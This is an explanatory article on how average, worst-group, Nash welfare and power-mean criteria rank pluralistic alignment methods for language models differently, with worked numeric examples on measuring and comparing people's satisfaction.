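# Social welfare criteria for evaluating pluralistic alignment methods

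## Pluralistic alignment and four ways of scoring it

Pluralistic alignment is the part of AI alignment research that tries to make an AI system serve a population whose members hold conflicting values or preferences. Most of the work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. Researchers have proposed many methods, but few suit everybody equally well, so choosing the best one requires a way to combine many people's satisfaction into one judgment. Four criteria recur in the literature, and which method comes out best can depend on the criterion used. An evaluator can take the average, look only at the worst-served group, multiply the satisfaction scores together (a measure known as Nash welfare), or check whether each group's influence on the outputs matches its share of the population.

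### Why people want different answers

A question to a chatbot usually doesn't specify what a good answer would look like, so people judge the answer by their own values. For *CoVal*, a dataset from OpenAI, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries what a good answer to value-laden questions should do or avoid. The replies often conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the model should leave out moral and religious commentary unless the user asked for it. Another was that it should include the relevant Islamic context, and a third was that it should point out the patriarchal power dynamics. All three had positive ratings, although a criterion written in by a participant was rated only by that participant. When a manager asked for a legal way to avoid hiring women, some people wanted a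 clear moral objection and others wanted a neutral tone that did not scold.

People within the same country often disagree about which answers they prefer. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday prompts, three of which the researchers had curated to express different values. Within every country, the choices spread widely between traditional and secular values. The researchers also tested 21 language models, whose English answers clustered at the secular, self-expressive end and matched only 41% of the human preference scores. In the paper's example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users want a reply that affirms their faith, while others want a secular one.

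People also agree on some things. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the more than 1,000 people it surveyed largely agreed with the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. The company changed the document in response to some of the disagreements, and pluralistic methods are for the disagreements that remain.

### What a pluralistic method does

Pluralistic alignment covers several aims. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish them using the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A model with *Overton* pluralism presents the range of positions people hold. A *steerable* model answers faithfully from a stated perspective, such as priority for people with limited mobility. A model with *distributional* pluralism matches how common each position is, so if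 half the population favours broad expansion, the model should favour it about half the time.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in a more collective sense. Its method learns each party's preferences separately and then picks one policy for everybody by an explicit rule. DeepMind built an early system of this type, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022). Small groups of people in the United Kingdom wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 candidate consensus statements, a second model predicted how strongly each member would agree with each draft, and a formula combined the predictions into a score for the group. The system kept the highest-scoring draft.

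### Training on human comparisons

Most of these methods modify a standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it, developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations of good answers. Annotators then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, since choosing the better of two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. From these choices the developers train a *reward model*, which gives every answer a score r. The usual assumption is that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

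P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 1 predicts that about 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring answer. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. In the last stage, the developers adjust the language model, now called the *policy*, so that its answers get high rewards. A penalty keeps it close to the model they started from, because a policy that drifts too far can produce answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Some newer methods, most notably direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

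This procedure treats annotators as interchangeable, and the reward model has to settle their disagreements somehow. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that in an idealised case, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each answer any score, the fitted reward ranks answers exactly as the Borda count would. This eighteenth-century voting rule ranks answers by how often they beat a randomly drawn alternative. Ordinary training therefore already contains a rule for combining people's preferences, though few developers would say they had chosen one.

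Zhong and colleagues show by example that pooling votes can hide a compromise. Half the population values answers X, Y and Z at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Every pair of answers splits the pooled votes evenly, so a single reward model fitted to those votes has no basis for scoring Y above X, even though Y gives both halves ½ and X gives one half nothing. If the developers record which half cast each vote, they can fit two reward models and identify Y as the compromise.

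### The satisfaction table

An evaluator compares finished methods using a table with a row for each method and a column for each person or group. Each cell holds a *satisfaction* score, which measures how well that method's outputs suit that person or group. Economists call this score utility. Zhong and colleagues define it as the reward a party receives from the policy's answers, averaged over prompts. A method's row of scores is its *satisfaction profile*.

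In a minimal example, Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Suppose method A always gives the first response and method B always gives the second.

| Method | First half of the population | Second half of the population |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 1 |

How an evaluator divides the population into columns can hide a model's failures. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two equally large groups, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer a certain option. A model that assigns 20% to the first group and 80% to the second still reproduces the overall 50–50 split exactly. It has no error when scored with one column for the whole population, but is off by 60 percentage points on each group when scored with two. Using finer columns also has a drawback, since each rests on fewer respondents.

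An *aggregation rule* is a formula that turns a row of the table into one number or one choice. It can be part of the *training objective*, which is the quantity that a method's builders set it to maximise, or of the *evaluation criterion*, which is the standard that an evaluator applies to the finished methods. The main system of Bakker and colleagues used the average of predicted agreement in its objective, but an evaluator could judge the same system by the lowest agreement rating that any real group member gave.

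Even when both points use the same rule, the quantities can differ, because training works with estimates. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proves that its method for deciding whose preferences to collect maximises a welfare formula over estimated quantities, but states that this does not establish that the resulting policy maximises welfare. Halpern and colleagues point out more generally that a reward model with good aggregation properties need not lead to a policy that has them. The cells of the table should therefore describe what the finished policy does for people, not the properties of its reward model.

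### Average, worst group and Nash welfare

Write u₁, u₂, …, uₙ for the scores in one row. *Average satisfaction*, or the utilitarian criterion, is

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Methods A and B both average 2, so this criterion ranks them equally. A unit of satisfaction counts the same whoever receives it, so the extra unit B gives to the first half offsets the unit it takes from the second.

*Worst-group satisfaction* is the lowest score in the row:

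min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

Economists also call it the egalitarian, max-min or Rawlsian criterion, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by the position of the worst-off. A scores 2 and B scores 1, so A wins. Only the minimum affects the result, so A would still win if B gave the first half 300.

*Nash welfare* multiplies the scores and takes the nth root, which gives their geometric mean:

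(u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ)^(1/n)

The product is 4 for A and 3 for B, and the square roots are 2 and about 1.73. A wins again, this time because multiplication responds to proportional changes. Raising a score from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while raising one from 2 to 3 multiplies it by only 1.5. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) accordingly describes the geometric mean as reducing the influence of users whose scores are far above the rest.

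Nash welfare needs positive scores measured from a stated zero point. A single zero makes the product zero, however high the other scores are. The zero point is hard to set for methods trained on comparisons, which show only differences between rewards. Zhong and colleagues add a fixed constant to every reward to keep the scores positive, and note that a different constant may lead to a different winning policy.

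The result for A also depends on the two groups being the same size. All three formulas above give each column the same weight, which Zhong and colleagues rightly call a normative choice. Suppose the first group made up 90% of the population and the evaluator weighted the columns by size. B's average would rise to 2.8 and its weighted Nash welfare to about 2.69, both above A's 2, so only the minimum would still favour A.

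### One family, several notations

The three formulas belong to a single family, the *power mean*. Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, use it to study which voting rules produce the most welfare, and define it with a parameter p:

M(p) = ((u₁^p + u₂^p + … + uₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Setting p = 1 gives the average. At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the definition uses the geometric mean, which M(p) approaches as p approaches 0. (For p near 0, u^p is close to 1 + p log u, so log M(p) approaches the average of the log scores, which is the log of the geometric mean.) As p falls towards minus infinity, M(p) approaches the lowest score.

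Method A scores 2 at every p, because all its scores are equal. B's score moves:

| p | Criterion | Method A | Method B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no common name | 2 | 2.24 | B |
| 1 | average | 2 | 2 | tie |
| 0 | Nash welfare | 2 | 1.73 | A |
| −1 | harmonic mean | 2 | 1.50 | A |
| towards −∞ | worst group | 2 | 1 | A |

The two profiles tie at p = 1, while the even profile scores higher for any p below 1 and the uneven one for any p above it. Few people would want a welfare criterion that rewards inequality for its own sake, and Zhong and colleagues restrict the family to p ≤ 1.

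A second boundary is at p = 0. *GTAlign* (2025), which combines the welfare of a user with that of the language model, requires total welfare to be zero whenever either side gets nothing. Only values of p at or below zero meet this requirement. At p = ½, for example, a method could leave one side with nothing and still score above zero.

Papers write the parameter p in different ways, which are easy to confuse. Bakker and colleagues use *inequality aversion*, which equals 1 − p and so increases as p decreases.

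| Source | Symbol | Average | Nash welfare | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Mattei | p | 1 | 0 | −∞ |
| *GTAlign* | ρ | 1 | 0 | −∞ |
| Zhong and colleagues | α | 1 | 0 | −∞ |
| Bakker and colleagues | α = 1 − p | 0 | 1 | +∞ |

The last two rows both use α, but with the values for average and Nash welfare swapped. α = 1 means the average in one paper and Nash welfare in the other, so comparing reported results requires checking the formula first.

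*Proportional representation*, which falls outside this family, requires a group's influence on a set, sequence or distribution of outputs to match the group's share of the population. Wu and Bodhwani's distributional pluralism is similar, but uses response frequencies instead of influence.

The power-mean criteria all require the numbers in the table's cells, which ordinary comparison data do not provide. In the example, the first half of the population would choose the response worth 3 to them and the second half would choose the one worth 2, so the votes would split evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, even in simple models of how people choose, a single comparison from each annotator is not enough to determine which response is better under a more egalitarian criterion. To fill in the table, an evaluator has to learn how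 much each person prefers one response to the other.

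## Measuring satisfaction on a scale that can be compared between people

Evaluators can fill in the satisfaction table with ratings, win rates, reward-model scores, or a model's accuracy in predicting a person's choices. All of these measures are noisy, and each omits something about how well a method serves people. Collecting more data of the same kind also can't establish whether a 4 from one person means the same as a 4 from another.

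### Four sources of scores

Ratings are the most direct source of satisfaction scores. A person reads an answer and marks how far they agree that it is, for example, helpful. Unlike a vote, a rating can show how strong an opinion is, but people use rating scales differently. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao et al., 2025) cites survey research in which respondents tended to avoid the ends of a scale, and the scale's format affected how often they agreed or gave extreme answers. A rating also covers only the quality named in the question. In the paper's own study, participants also rated 20.8% of the emotionally aware answers as toxic, so anyone who wants a single satisfaction score must decide how much each quality counts.

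A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a person prefers a method's answer to a rival's. It measures how often the method wins but not by how much, and it depends on which rivals are included. Suppose a method beats answer A in 90% of comparisons and answer B in 10%, so its win rate against the two is 50%. Adding eight paraphrases of A would raise the win rate to 82%, although the method hasn't changed. Halpern and colleagues describe the same weakness in the Borda count, which is itself a kind of win rate.

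Reward-model scores are inferred from how often people choose one answer over another, so they measure how consistently people choose. Someone who always notices the same minor flaw therefore gets larger gaps between scores than someone who cares a great deal but chooses erratically. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, and the fitted scores can be badly wrong. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that some reward models give the lower score to an answer that every annotator prefers. This can happen because the model has to fit all the comparisons with one limited set of parameters, and getting a unanimous judgement wrong may improve the fit to the rest.

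Prediction accuracy is the share of a person's choices that a model predicts correctly, usually on choices it did not see in training. *Who Should We Listen to More?* builds its utilities from a related metric, the Brier score, which measures the error of probability forecasts. High accuracy does not mean that a model serves a person well, since it could predict perfectly that the person will dislike everything it writes. People also differ in how predictable they are. If someone answers the same question differently on different days, no model can score highly for that person, however good its answers are.

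### Which comparisons each criterion needs

In the 1970s, economists began to work out what an evaluator must assume about different people's scores before applying a given criterion. The main results are from Amartya Sen (1977), Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers (1977), and Kevin Roberts (1980). *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) summarises them for AI systems that make decisions for a society. The economists ask which changes to the scores would leave the facts the same, as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does for temperature. A criterion is usable only if none of those changes can alter its ranking.

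Suppose method X gives two equally large groups scores of 9 and 1, and method Y gives them 4 and 2. X has the higher average (5 against 3) and the higher product (9 against 8), while Y has the higher minimum (2 against 1). The table shows which method ranks higher under each criterion after various changes to the scores.

| Change to the scores | X | Y | Average | Worst group | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
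| None | (9, 1) | (4, 2) | X | Y | X |
| Multiply the second group's by 10 | (9, 10) | (4, 20) | Y | X | X |
| Add 5 to the second group's | (9, 6) | (4, 7) | X | X | X |
| Subtract 0.5 from everyone's | (8.5, 0.5) | (3.5, 1.5) | X | Y | Y |
| Relabel 1, 2, 4, 9 as 1, 4, 5, 6 | (6, 1) | (5, 4) | Y | Y | Y |

The average requires comparable units, meaning one extra point must represent the same gain for everyone. Multiplying the second group's scores by 10 breaks this condition and changes the winner. But the groups don't need a common zero. Adding 5 to the second group's scores raises both methods' averages by 2.5, so X keeps its lead of 2 points.

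The minimum requires satisfaction levels that can be compared between groups. The evaluator must be able to say that the second group under Y is worse off than the first group under X, and adding 5 to one group's scores changes which of these comparisons hold. The steps on the scale can be uneven, though. Relabelling 1, 2, 4 and 9 as 1, 4, 5 and 6 distorts the distances between scores, but the minimum still selects Y because the relabelling applies to everyone and preserves the order.

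Nash welfare needs a meaningful zero for each person but no common unit. Multiplying one group's scores by 10 multiplies both methods' products by 10, so the ranking stays the same. Subtracting 0.5 from every score moves the zero, and the products become 4.25 for X and 5.25 for Y. Roberts's classification, as Berdoz and Wattenhofer present it, includes Nash welfare only under the strongest assumption, a shared unit and a shared zero, which makes every power mean usable, but Nash welfare alone requires less. In 1979, Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura derived it without comparing people's units, by measuring each person's gain from an outcome that is among the worst for everybody.

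Because Nash welfare doesn't use a common unit, it ignores a tenfold difference in scale even when that difference reflects how much people have at stake. If Y really did give the second group ten more points than X and the first group five fewer, Nash welfare would still choose X. This is an advantage if the evaluator wants to ignore arbitrary differences in scale, but a serious omission if those differences are meaningful.

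If an evaluator assumes that scores can't be compared between people and have no fixed zero, each person's scores can be stretched and shifted independently. No rule can then treat people equally, respect unanimous preferences and rank two options without regard to the others, for every possible set of scores. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026), which applies this theory to electricity generation, cites this impossibility result by Sen and others.

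There is also a compromise for scores that have no natural zero. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, define *risk-adjusted welfare* as

average satisfaction − α × standard deviation

where α sets how heavily inequality counts. X scores 5 − 4α and Y scores 3 − α, so Y wins once α exceeds ⅔. Adding a constant to everyone's scores, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves this ranking unchanged. The formula does require both comparable units and comparable levels. A large α can also penalise a method that benefits everyone. At α = 2, a method that gives both groups 1 scores 1, and one that gives them 9 and 2 scores −1.5.

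### Common repairs and what they assume

The most common fix is to rescale each person's scores so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1. This gives everyone the same range, but the evaluator then assumes that the difference between worst and best matters equally to everyone. Someone who barely prefers one option to another counts as much as someone who cares a lot about the choice. Berdoz and Wattenhofer state that reporting utilities on a bounded scale does not make them comparable between people.

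Rescaling also makes the comparison of two methods depend on which other methods are included. With only X and Y, each group gives 1 to its favourite and 0 to the other, so the strength of preference is lost and the methods tie. If a third method gives the groups 0 and 1.5, the first group's range becomes 0 to 9, the second group's stays at 1 to 2, and Y beats X by an average of 0.72 to 0.5. If the third method gives the groups 0 and 6 instead, the second group's range widens to 1 to 6, Y's average falls to 0.32, and X wins, even though nobody's opinion of X or Y has changed. An evaluator can avoid this by fixing the ends of the scale in advance, for example with two reference answers that every participant rates, but must then argue that the worse answer is equally bad for everybody and the better one equally good.

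Another fix is to measure each person's gain over a reference model. This sets a zero point and removes any constant that a person adds to all their ratings, but the choice of reference can decide the winner. If the reference model gives the two groups satisfaction of 3.5 and 0, the gains are 5.5 and 1 for X, and 0.5 and 2 for Y, so X scores higher on both the minimum and Nash welfare. If it gives them 2 and 0.9, the gains are 7 and 0.1 for X, and 2 and 1.1 for Y, so Y scores higher on both. X has the higher average gain in either case.

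When satisfaction is measured as gains, maximising the minimum also helps whoever gains least, who may already have been well served, instead of whoever ends up worst off. The evaluator is treating the reference model's distribution of satisfaction as a fair starting point, which is hard to defend if that model favours the majority. Nash welfare needs positive scores, so it also can't be used when a method leaves somebody worse off than the reference model did.

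One use of a reference point avoids comparisons between people. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) defines *uplift* as an improvement for every type of person over what they would achieve by doing the task alone. Checking for uplift requires knowing only whether each type of person gains. Uplift is a useful minimum standard, but it can't be used to rank X and Y if both meet it.

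Converting satisfaction into money doesn't guarantee that it can be compared between people. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), a work of economic theory, calls people's utilities comparable when a single common unit can express them all. One of its examples uses money-metric utilities, which express each household's satisfaction as an amount of money at fixed reference prices. These amounts don't share a common unit of welfare, and adding them up selects a different policy from adding up comparable utilities.

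### When groups rate the same answers differently

Ali and colleagues provide real data on this problem. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five answers for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings. The answers came from a model without safety filters and all responded to gender-related prompts. Each participant's five answers were a random sample from a shared pool of 1,761 prompt–answer pairs, so the groups saw similar but not identical material.

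The researchers then estimated how ratings varied with country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity. For this analysis they reduced the five-point scale to disagree, neutral and agree. The table gives odds ratios for three groups. A value above 1 means the group tended to give higher ratings than its comparison group.

| Quality | Men (compared with women) | Conservatives (compared with liberals) | Black participants (compared with White) |
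|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.82* | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| Stereotypical bias | 0.79* | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Emotional awareness | 1.01 | 1.27* | 1.44* |
| Sensitivity | 1.07 | 1.28* | 1.58* |
| Helpfulness | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.11 |

Asterisks mark statistically significant differences. Country made no significant difference on any of the five qualities.

The paper's abstract says men rated answers "18% less toxic", but the 18% is a reduction in odds, not in the score. If a woman had a 50% chance of rating an answer at or above a given toxicity level, a comparable man would have a chance of about 45%. The abstract also gives the gap between conservatives and liberals on emotional awareness as 27.9%, but that is the figure for sensitivity. The figure for emotional awareness is 27.1%.

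The gaps could mean that the groups judged the answers differently, or that they made the same judgements and used the scale differently. A general habit of agreeing with statements can't fully explain the gaps, because it would raise a group's ratings on all five qualities. Conservatives gave higher ratings than liberals for emotional awareness and sensitivity, but nearly the same ratings for helpfulness. Black participants showed a similar pattern, and men differed from women only on the two negative qualities.

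This suggests a difference in judgement but doesn't prove one. Two people might react to an answer in the same way but have different thresholds for calling it "toxic", which would produce a gap on that quality alone. Ali and colleagues also fine-tuned models on each group's feedback, and those trained on women's ratings became slightly less toxic than those trained on men's. A difference in judgement could explain this result, but so could different thresholds for "toxic", since they could also have changed the training data.

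A better test would ask the same participants both to rate answers and to choose between pairs of them. A person who rates everything one point higher still makes the same choices. If two groups' ratings differ but their choices match, the more likely explanation is that they use the scale differently. Different choices would show that the groups rank the answers differently. Survey researchers also use *anchoring vignettes*, fixed examples that everyone rates, to estimate how each person uses the scale.

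Without such a test, an evaluator could remove the gaps by subtracting each group's mean rating. This corrects for a group that rates everything too low, but it also hides the low satisfaction of a group that every method serves badly. For X and Y, the subtraction gives scores of (2.5, −0.5) and (−2.5, 0.5), so the method with the higher minimum changes from Y to X. Reporting the worst-group result both with and without the correction is safer. If the two results favor different methods, the choice depends on an assumption about how the groups use the scale.

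Demographic groups are also a rough way to divide people. Agreement on toxicity within each group was modest (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). A group's mean can therefore hide large differences among its members.

### What one comparison per person cannot show

Pairwise choices avoid the problem of rating scales because each person compares two answers by their own standards, but these choices don't record how strongly the person prefers one. If 60% of people prefer one answer by 1 point and 40% prefer the other by 3 points, the first answer wins the vote, but the second has an average satisfaction 0.6 points higher. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) therefore concludes that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous pairwise preferences.

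Halpern and colleagues summarise how much this can cost. The measure is *distortion*, which divides the best achievable average satisfaction by what a method actually achieves, in the worst case consistent with the votes. The results assume that everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and use a parameter η for how sharply people's choices respond to differences in reward. When η is large, people choose the better answer almost every time, even if it is only slightly better, so the votes reveal little about strength. With one comparison per person, no rule can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. Ordinary reward learning can do at least twice as badly, while a method called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit. (Its name refers to the Nash equilibrium of a game and has nothing to do with Nash welfare.)

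Criteria that depend on inequality face a further obstacle, because votes can't distinguish a population that is indifferent to something from one that is split over it. Ge and colleagues prove this with an example. In a simple version, answers differ in how religious and how detailed they are. In one population, half the people want religious answers, half want secular ones, and nobody cares about detail. In the other, people are split over detail and nobody cares about religion. The table shows the satisfaction of the two halves of each population, with 0 for a neutral reaction.

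| Population | Strongly religious answer | Very detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Split over religion | +1 and −1 | 0 and 0 |
| Split over detail | 0 and 0 | +1 and −1 |

Every comparison comes out 50–50 in both populations, either because the two halves cancel out or because people are indifferent and choose at random. Both answers also average 0 in both populations. Judged by the minimum, the detailed answer is better in the first population and the religious answer is better in the second, but the data are identical, so no analysis of them can determine which answer is right. More participants wouldn't help as long as each makes only one choice.

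### What richer questions add

A second, different question to the same person breaks the tie. If the population is split over religion, people who choose the religious answer to one prompt will also tend to choose it for another. If it is split over detail, their two choices about religion will be unrelated. Ge and colleagues represent each person's preferences as a vector θ and each answer's features as a vector φ, so that satisfaction is the product θ · φ. Single choices reveal the average of θ, which is enough to calculate average satisfaction. Pairs of choices also reveal the average of θθᵀ, which records how preferences vary together. The variance of satisfaction with any answer φ is then

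φᵀ M₂ φ − (M₁ · φ)²

where M₁ is the average of θ and M₂ is the average of θθᵀ. The researchers prove that two comparisons per person are in principle enough to recover the whole distribution of θ. A single *graded* comparison, in which people state whether their preference exceeds a set strength, is also enough.

The finding that single choices reveal average satisfaction is compatible with the earlier impossibility result because it relies on extra assumptions: satisfaction is linear in an answer's features, researchers can ask about any combination of features, and every person's θ has length 1. The last assumption fixes the overall strength of each person's preferences, which votes do not reveal.

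In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) study the effects of repeating a question and letting people abstain. They distinguish three explanations for a 50–50 result. People may waver between the answers, hold stable and opposite preferences, or have no preference and pick an answer only because the survey requires one.

| Population | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer when asked again | Abstains if allowed |
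|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Split | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Indifferent | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Repeating the question identifies the split population, and an abstain option identifies the indifferent one, but separating all three populations requires both. Less even votes are ambiguous too. By the paper's formula, up to 60% of the responses in a 70–30 result could come from people with no preference. The researchers suggest collecting ordinary votes from most participants and repeats from a smaller subset, which would make the check affordable in a large survey.

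Asking people to choose the best of three answers also helps. Suppose half of one population ranks the answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, while in a second population all six possible rankings are equally common. Pairwise comparisons split evenly in both populations, but in a best-of-three question the first never chooses B and the second chooses it a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues cite a result by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues that, under certain structural conditions, best-of-three questions identify a population's preferences almost completely. They also note that response times can indicate how strong a preference is.

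None of these designs measures a common unit of satisfaction. In the model of Ge and colleagues, a person whose preferences were ten times stronger would still give the same answer to every pairwise question, and scaling every θ to length 1 removes the difference before the analysis begins. The model also lacks the zero point that Nash welfare needs, since θ · φ can be negative. An evaluator with two comparisons per person can calculate the worst-group score on this normalised scale, but still has to justify treating the groups' scales as equal.

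## How average, worst-group and Nash scores rank the same methods differently

When an evaluator compares two methods, one of them must win on at least two of the three criteria unless there is a tie. With three methods, a different one can win on each criterion. The example in this section assumes that scores run from 0 to 1, mean the same thing for every group and have a meaningful zero, so all three criteria apply.

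### One example with three winners

The population has three groups, which make up 60%, 30% and 10% of users.

| Method | Group 1 (60%) | Group 2 (30%) | Group 3 (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

To account for group size, the evaluator multiplies each score by the group's population share before adding, or raises it to the power of that share before multiplying. For method A, this gives

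average = 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.730

Nash welfare = 0.90^0.6 × 0.60^0.3 × 0.10^0.1 = 0.640

The minimum ignores population shares.

| Method | Average | Nash welfare | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.730** | 0.640 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.685 | **0.683** | 0.55 |
| C | 0.618 | 0.618 | **0.60** |

A has a higher average than B because it gives the majority 0.20 more. After weighting, this adds 0.12 to the average, while the losses to the two smaller groups subtract only 0.075. B beats A on Nash welfare, which depends on proportional changes. Group 3 gets less than a fifth as much from A as from B, and that loss outweighs the majority's 29% gain even though group 3 has only a tenth of the users. C has the highest minimum because it gives group 3 slightly more than B does.

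In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models on game-theory scenarios, the same outcome scores best on the average, worst-group and Nash criteria in 90% of scenarios.

### Where the winner changes

The power mean shows what happens between these criteria. With population shares w, it is

M(p) = (w₁u₁^p + w₂u₂^p + w₃u₃^p)^(1/p)

| p | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.730 | 0.685 | 0.618 | A |
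| 0.5 | 0.694 | 0.684 | 0.618 | A |
| 0 (Nash welfare) | 0.640 | 0.683 | 0.618 | B |
| −1 | 0.462 | 0.681 | 0.618 | B |
| −10 | 0.126 | 0.653 | 0.618 | B |
| −19 | 0.113 | 0.618 | 0.617 | B |
| −20 | 0.112 | 0.615 | 0.617 | C |
| towards −∞ (worst group) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.60 | C |

As p falls, the top-ranked method changes from A to B near p = 0.39, and from B to C only near p = −19. The second change comes so late because moving from B to C lowers satisfaction by 0.08 for each of 90% of users and raises it by only 0.05 for each of the other 10%, who make up group 3. The total loss is 14.4 times the total gain, so C is better only if a unit of satisfaction for group 3 counts at least 14.4 times as much as a unit for anyone else. Ranking by the minimum accepts any ratio of loss to gain. It would place B below a method that gave everyone 0.551, although that method would take almost 0.15 from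 each of 90% of users to give each of the rest 0.001.

Each crossing point is specific to a pair of methods. Without B, A would score highest down to about p = −0.15, and C would score highest below that. Preferring C to A therefore requires only slightly more weight on the worst-off than Nash welfare gives them, while preferring C to B requires far more.

Health surveys give a rough idea of how extreme p = −19 is. In *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016) asked people to choose between programmes that would add healthy years of life for the richest and poorest fifths of the population. The median inequality aversion (1 − p) among 244 respondents was 10.95, or p ≈ −10. In *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US*, Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson (2026) asked nearly the same questions and found a median of 9.1 among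 440 respondents, or p ≈ −8. B wins at both values. In both countries, the median answer implied valuing a gain for the poorest fifth six to seven times as highly as one for the richest, about half the ratio C needs. But an earlier English study that Robson and colleagues cite found an inequality aversion of 28.9, or p ≈ −28, where C wins.

These estimates are less precise than they look. In the US survey, one programme always gave the poorest fifth three extra years and the richest fifth seven. The other always gave the richest three, while the gain for the poorest fell from eight years to two over seven questions. The median respondent preferred the second programme when it gave the poorest four years, but not when it gave them three. Any inequality aversion above about 6.2 fits those answers, and the figure of 9.1 comes from assuming a switch at three and a half years. The earlier English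 study used half-year steps, which Robson and colleagues suggest as one reason for its higher figure. People may also care less about inequality in chatbot answers than in years of healthy life.

Robson and colleagues describe a real decision between two ways of reminding people to attend bowel cancer screening. Reminding everyone produces more health in total, with 4,000 quality-adjusted life years per 100,000 people against 3,850 for reminders aimed at the poorest. The targeted reminders rank higher once inequality aversion exceeds 8 (equivalently, once p falls below −7).

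A very negative p is not a safe substitute for the minimum. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) prove that with N equally weighted groups, the minimum is at least α times the power mean whenever

p ≤ −ln N / ln(1/α)

The same argument works with population weights, using 1 divided by the worst-off group's share in place of N. If that group has 10% of users, p must be about −229 or lower to guarantee that the minimum is at least 99% of the power mean. At p = −19, B's power mean is still 12% above its minimum.

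Kim and colleagues also measure how close a policy comes to the best available score at every p from 1 down to −∞. In the example, B always achieves at least 92% of the best score, while C can fall to 85% and A to 17%, so B is a reasonable choice for an evaluator who can't settle on a value of p. Other problems may have no single policy that scores well at every p. In their simulation of disaster relief, a single policy chosen by their main algorithm achieved only 71% of the best score at its worst p, and the algorithm needed two policies to reach 90%. For a programme of health calls to mothers in India, one policy achieved 92%.

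### Group weights are a separate choice

Weighting groups by population counts every person equally. An evaluator could instead weight every group equally, which gives each member of group 3 six times the weight of a member of group 1. B then ranks first by average score too.

| Method | Average, groups equal | Nash welfare, groups equal | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.533 | 0.378 | 0.10 |
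| B | **0.650** | **0.646** | 0.55 |
| C | 0.613 | 0.613 | **0.60** |

A no longer wins at any p up to 1, and C overtakes B at about p = −7.6 instead of −19. C would now win under the median answers in both health surveys. Readers therefore need to know the weights as well as p to identify the winner.

Weights also matter when the evaluator wants to count people equally but doesn't know the true group sizes. If group 3's share rises and the other two groups keep their 2:1 ratio, B's average score overtakes A's once group 3 exceeds about 18% of users. A survey that recruits extra members of small groups could easily push group 3 above that share, so the evaluator should reweight the results to match the population.

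How the evaluator groups people can also change the result. Suppose a survey records groups 2 and 3 as one group. The combined group's average score is then 0.475 under A, 0.6625 under B and 0.615 under C.

| Criterion (population weights) | Winner with three groups | Winner with groups 2 and 3 merged |
|---|---|---|
| Average | A | A |
| Nash welfare | B | A |
| Worst group | C | B |

Merging groups hides how badly A serves group 3, so A now scores highest on Nash welfare. C does not score highest on any criterion, although no user's satisfaction has changed.

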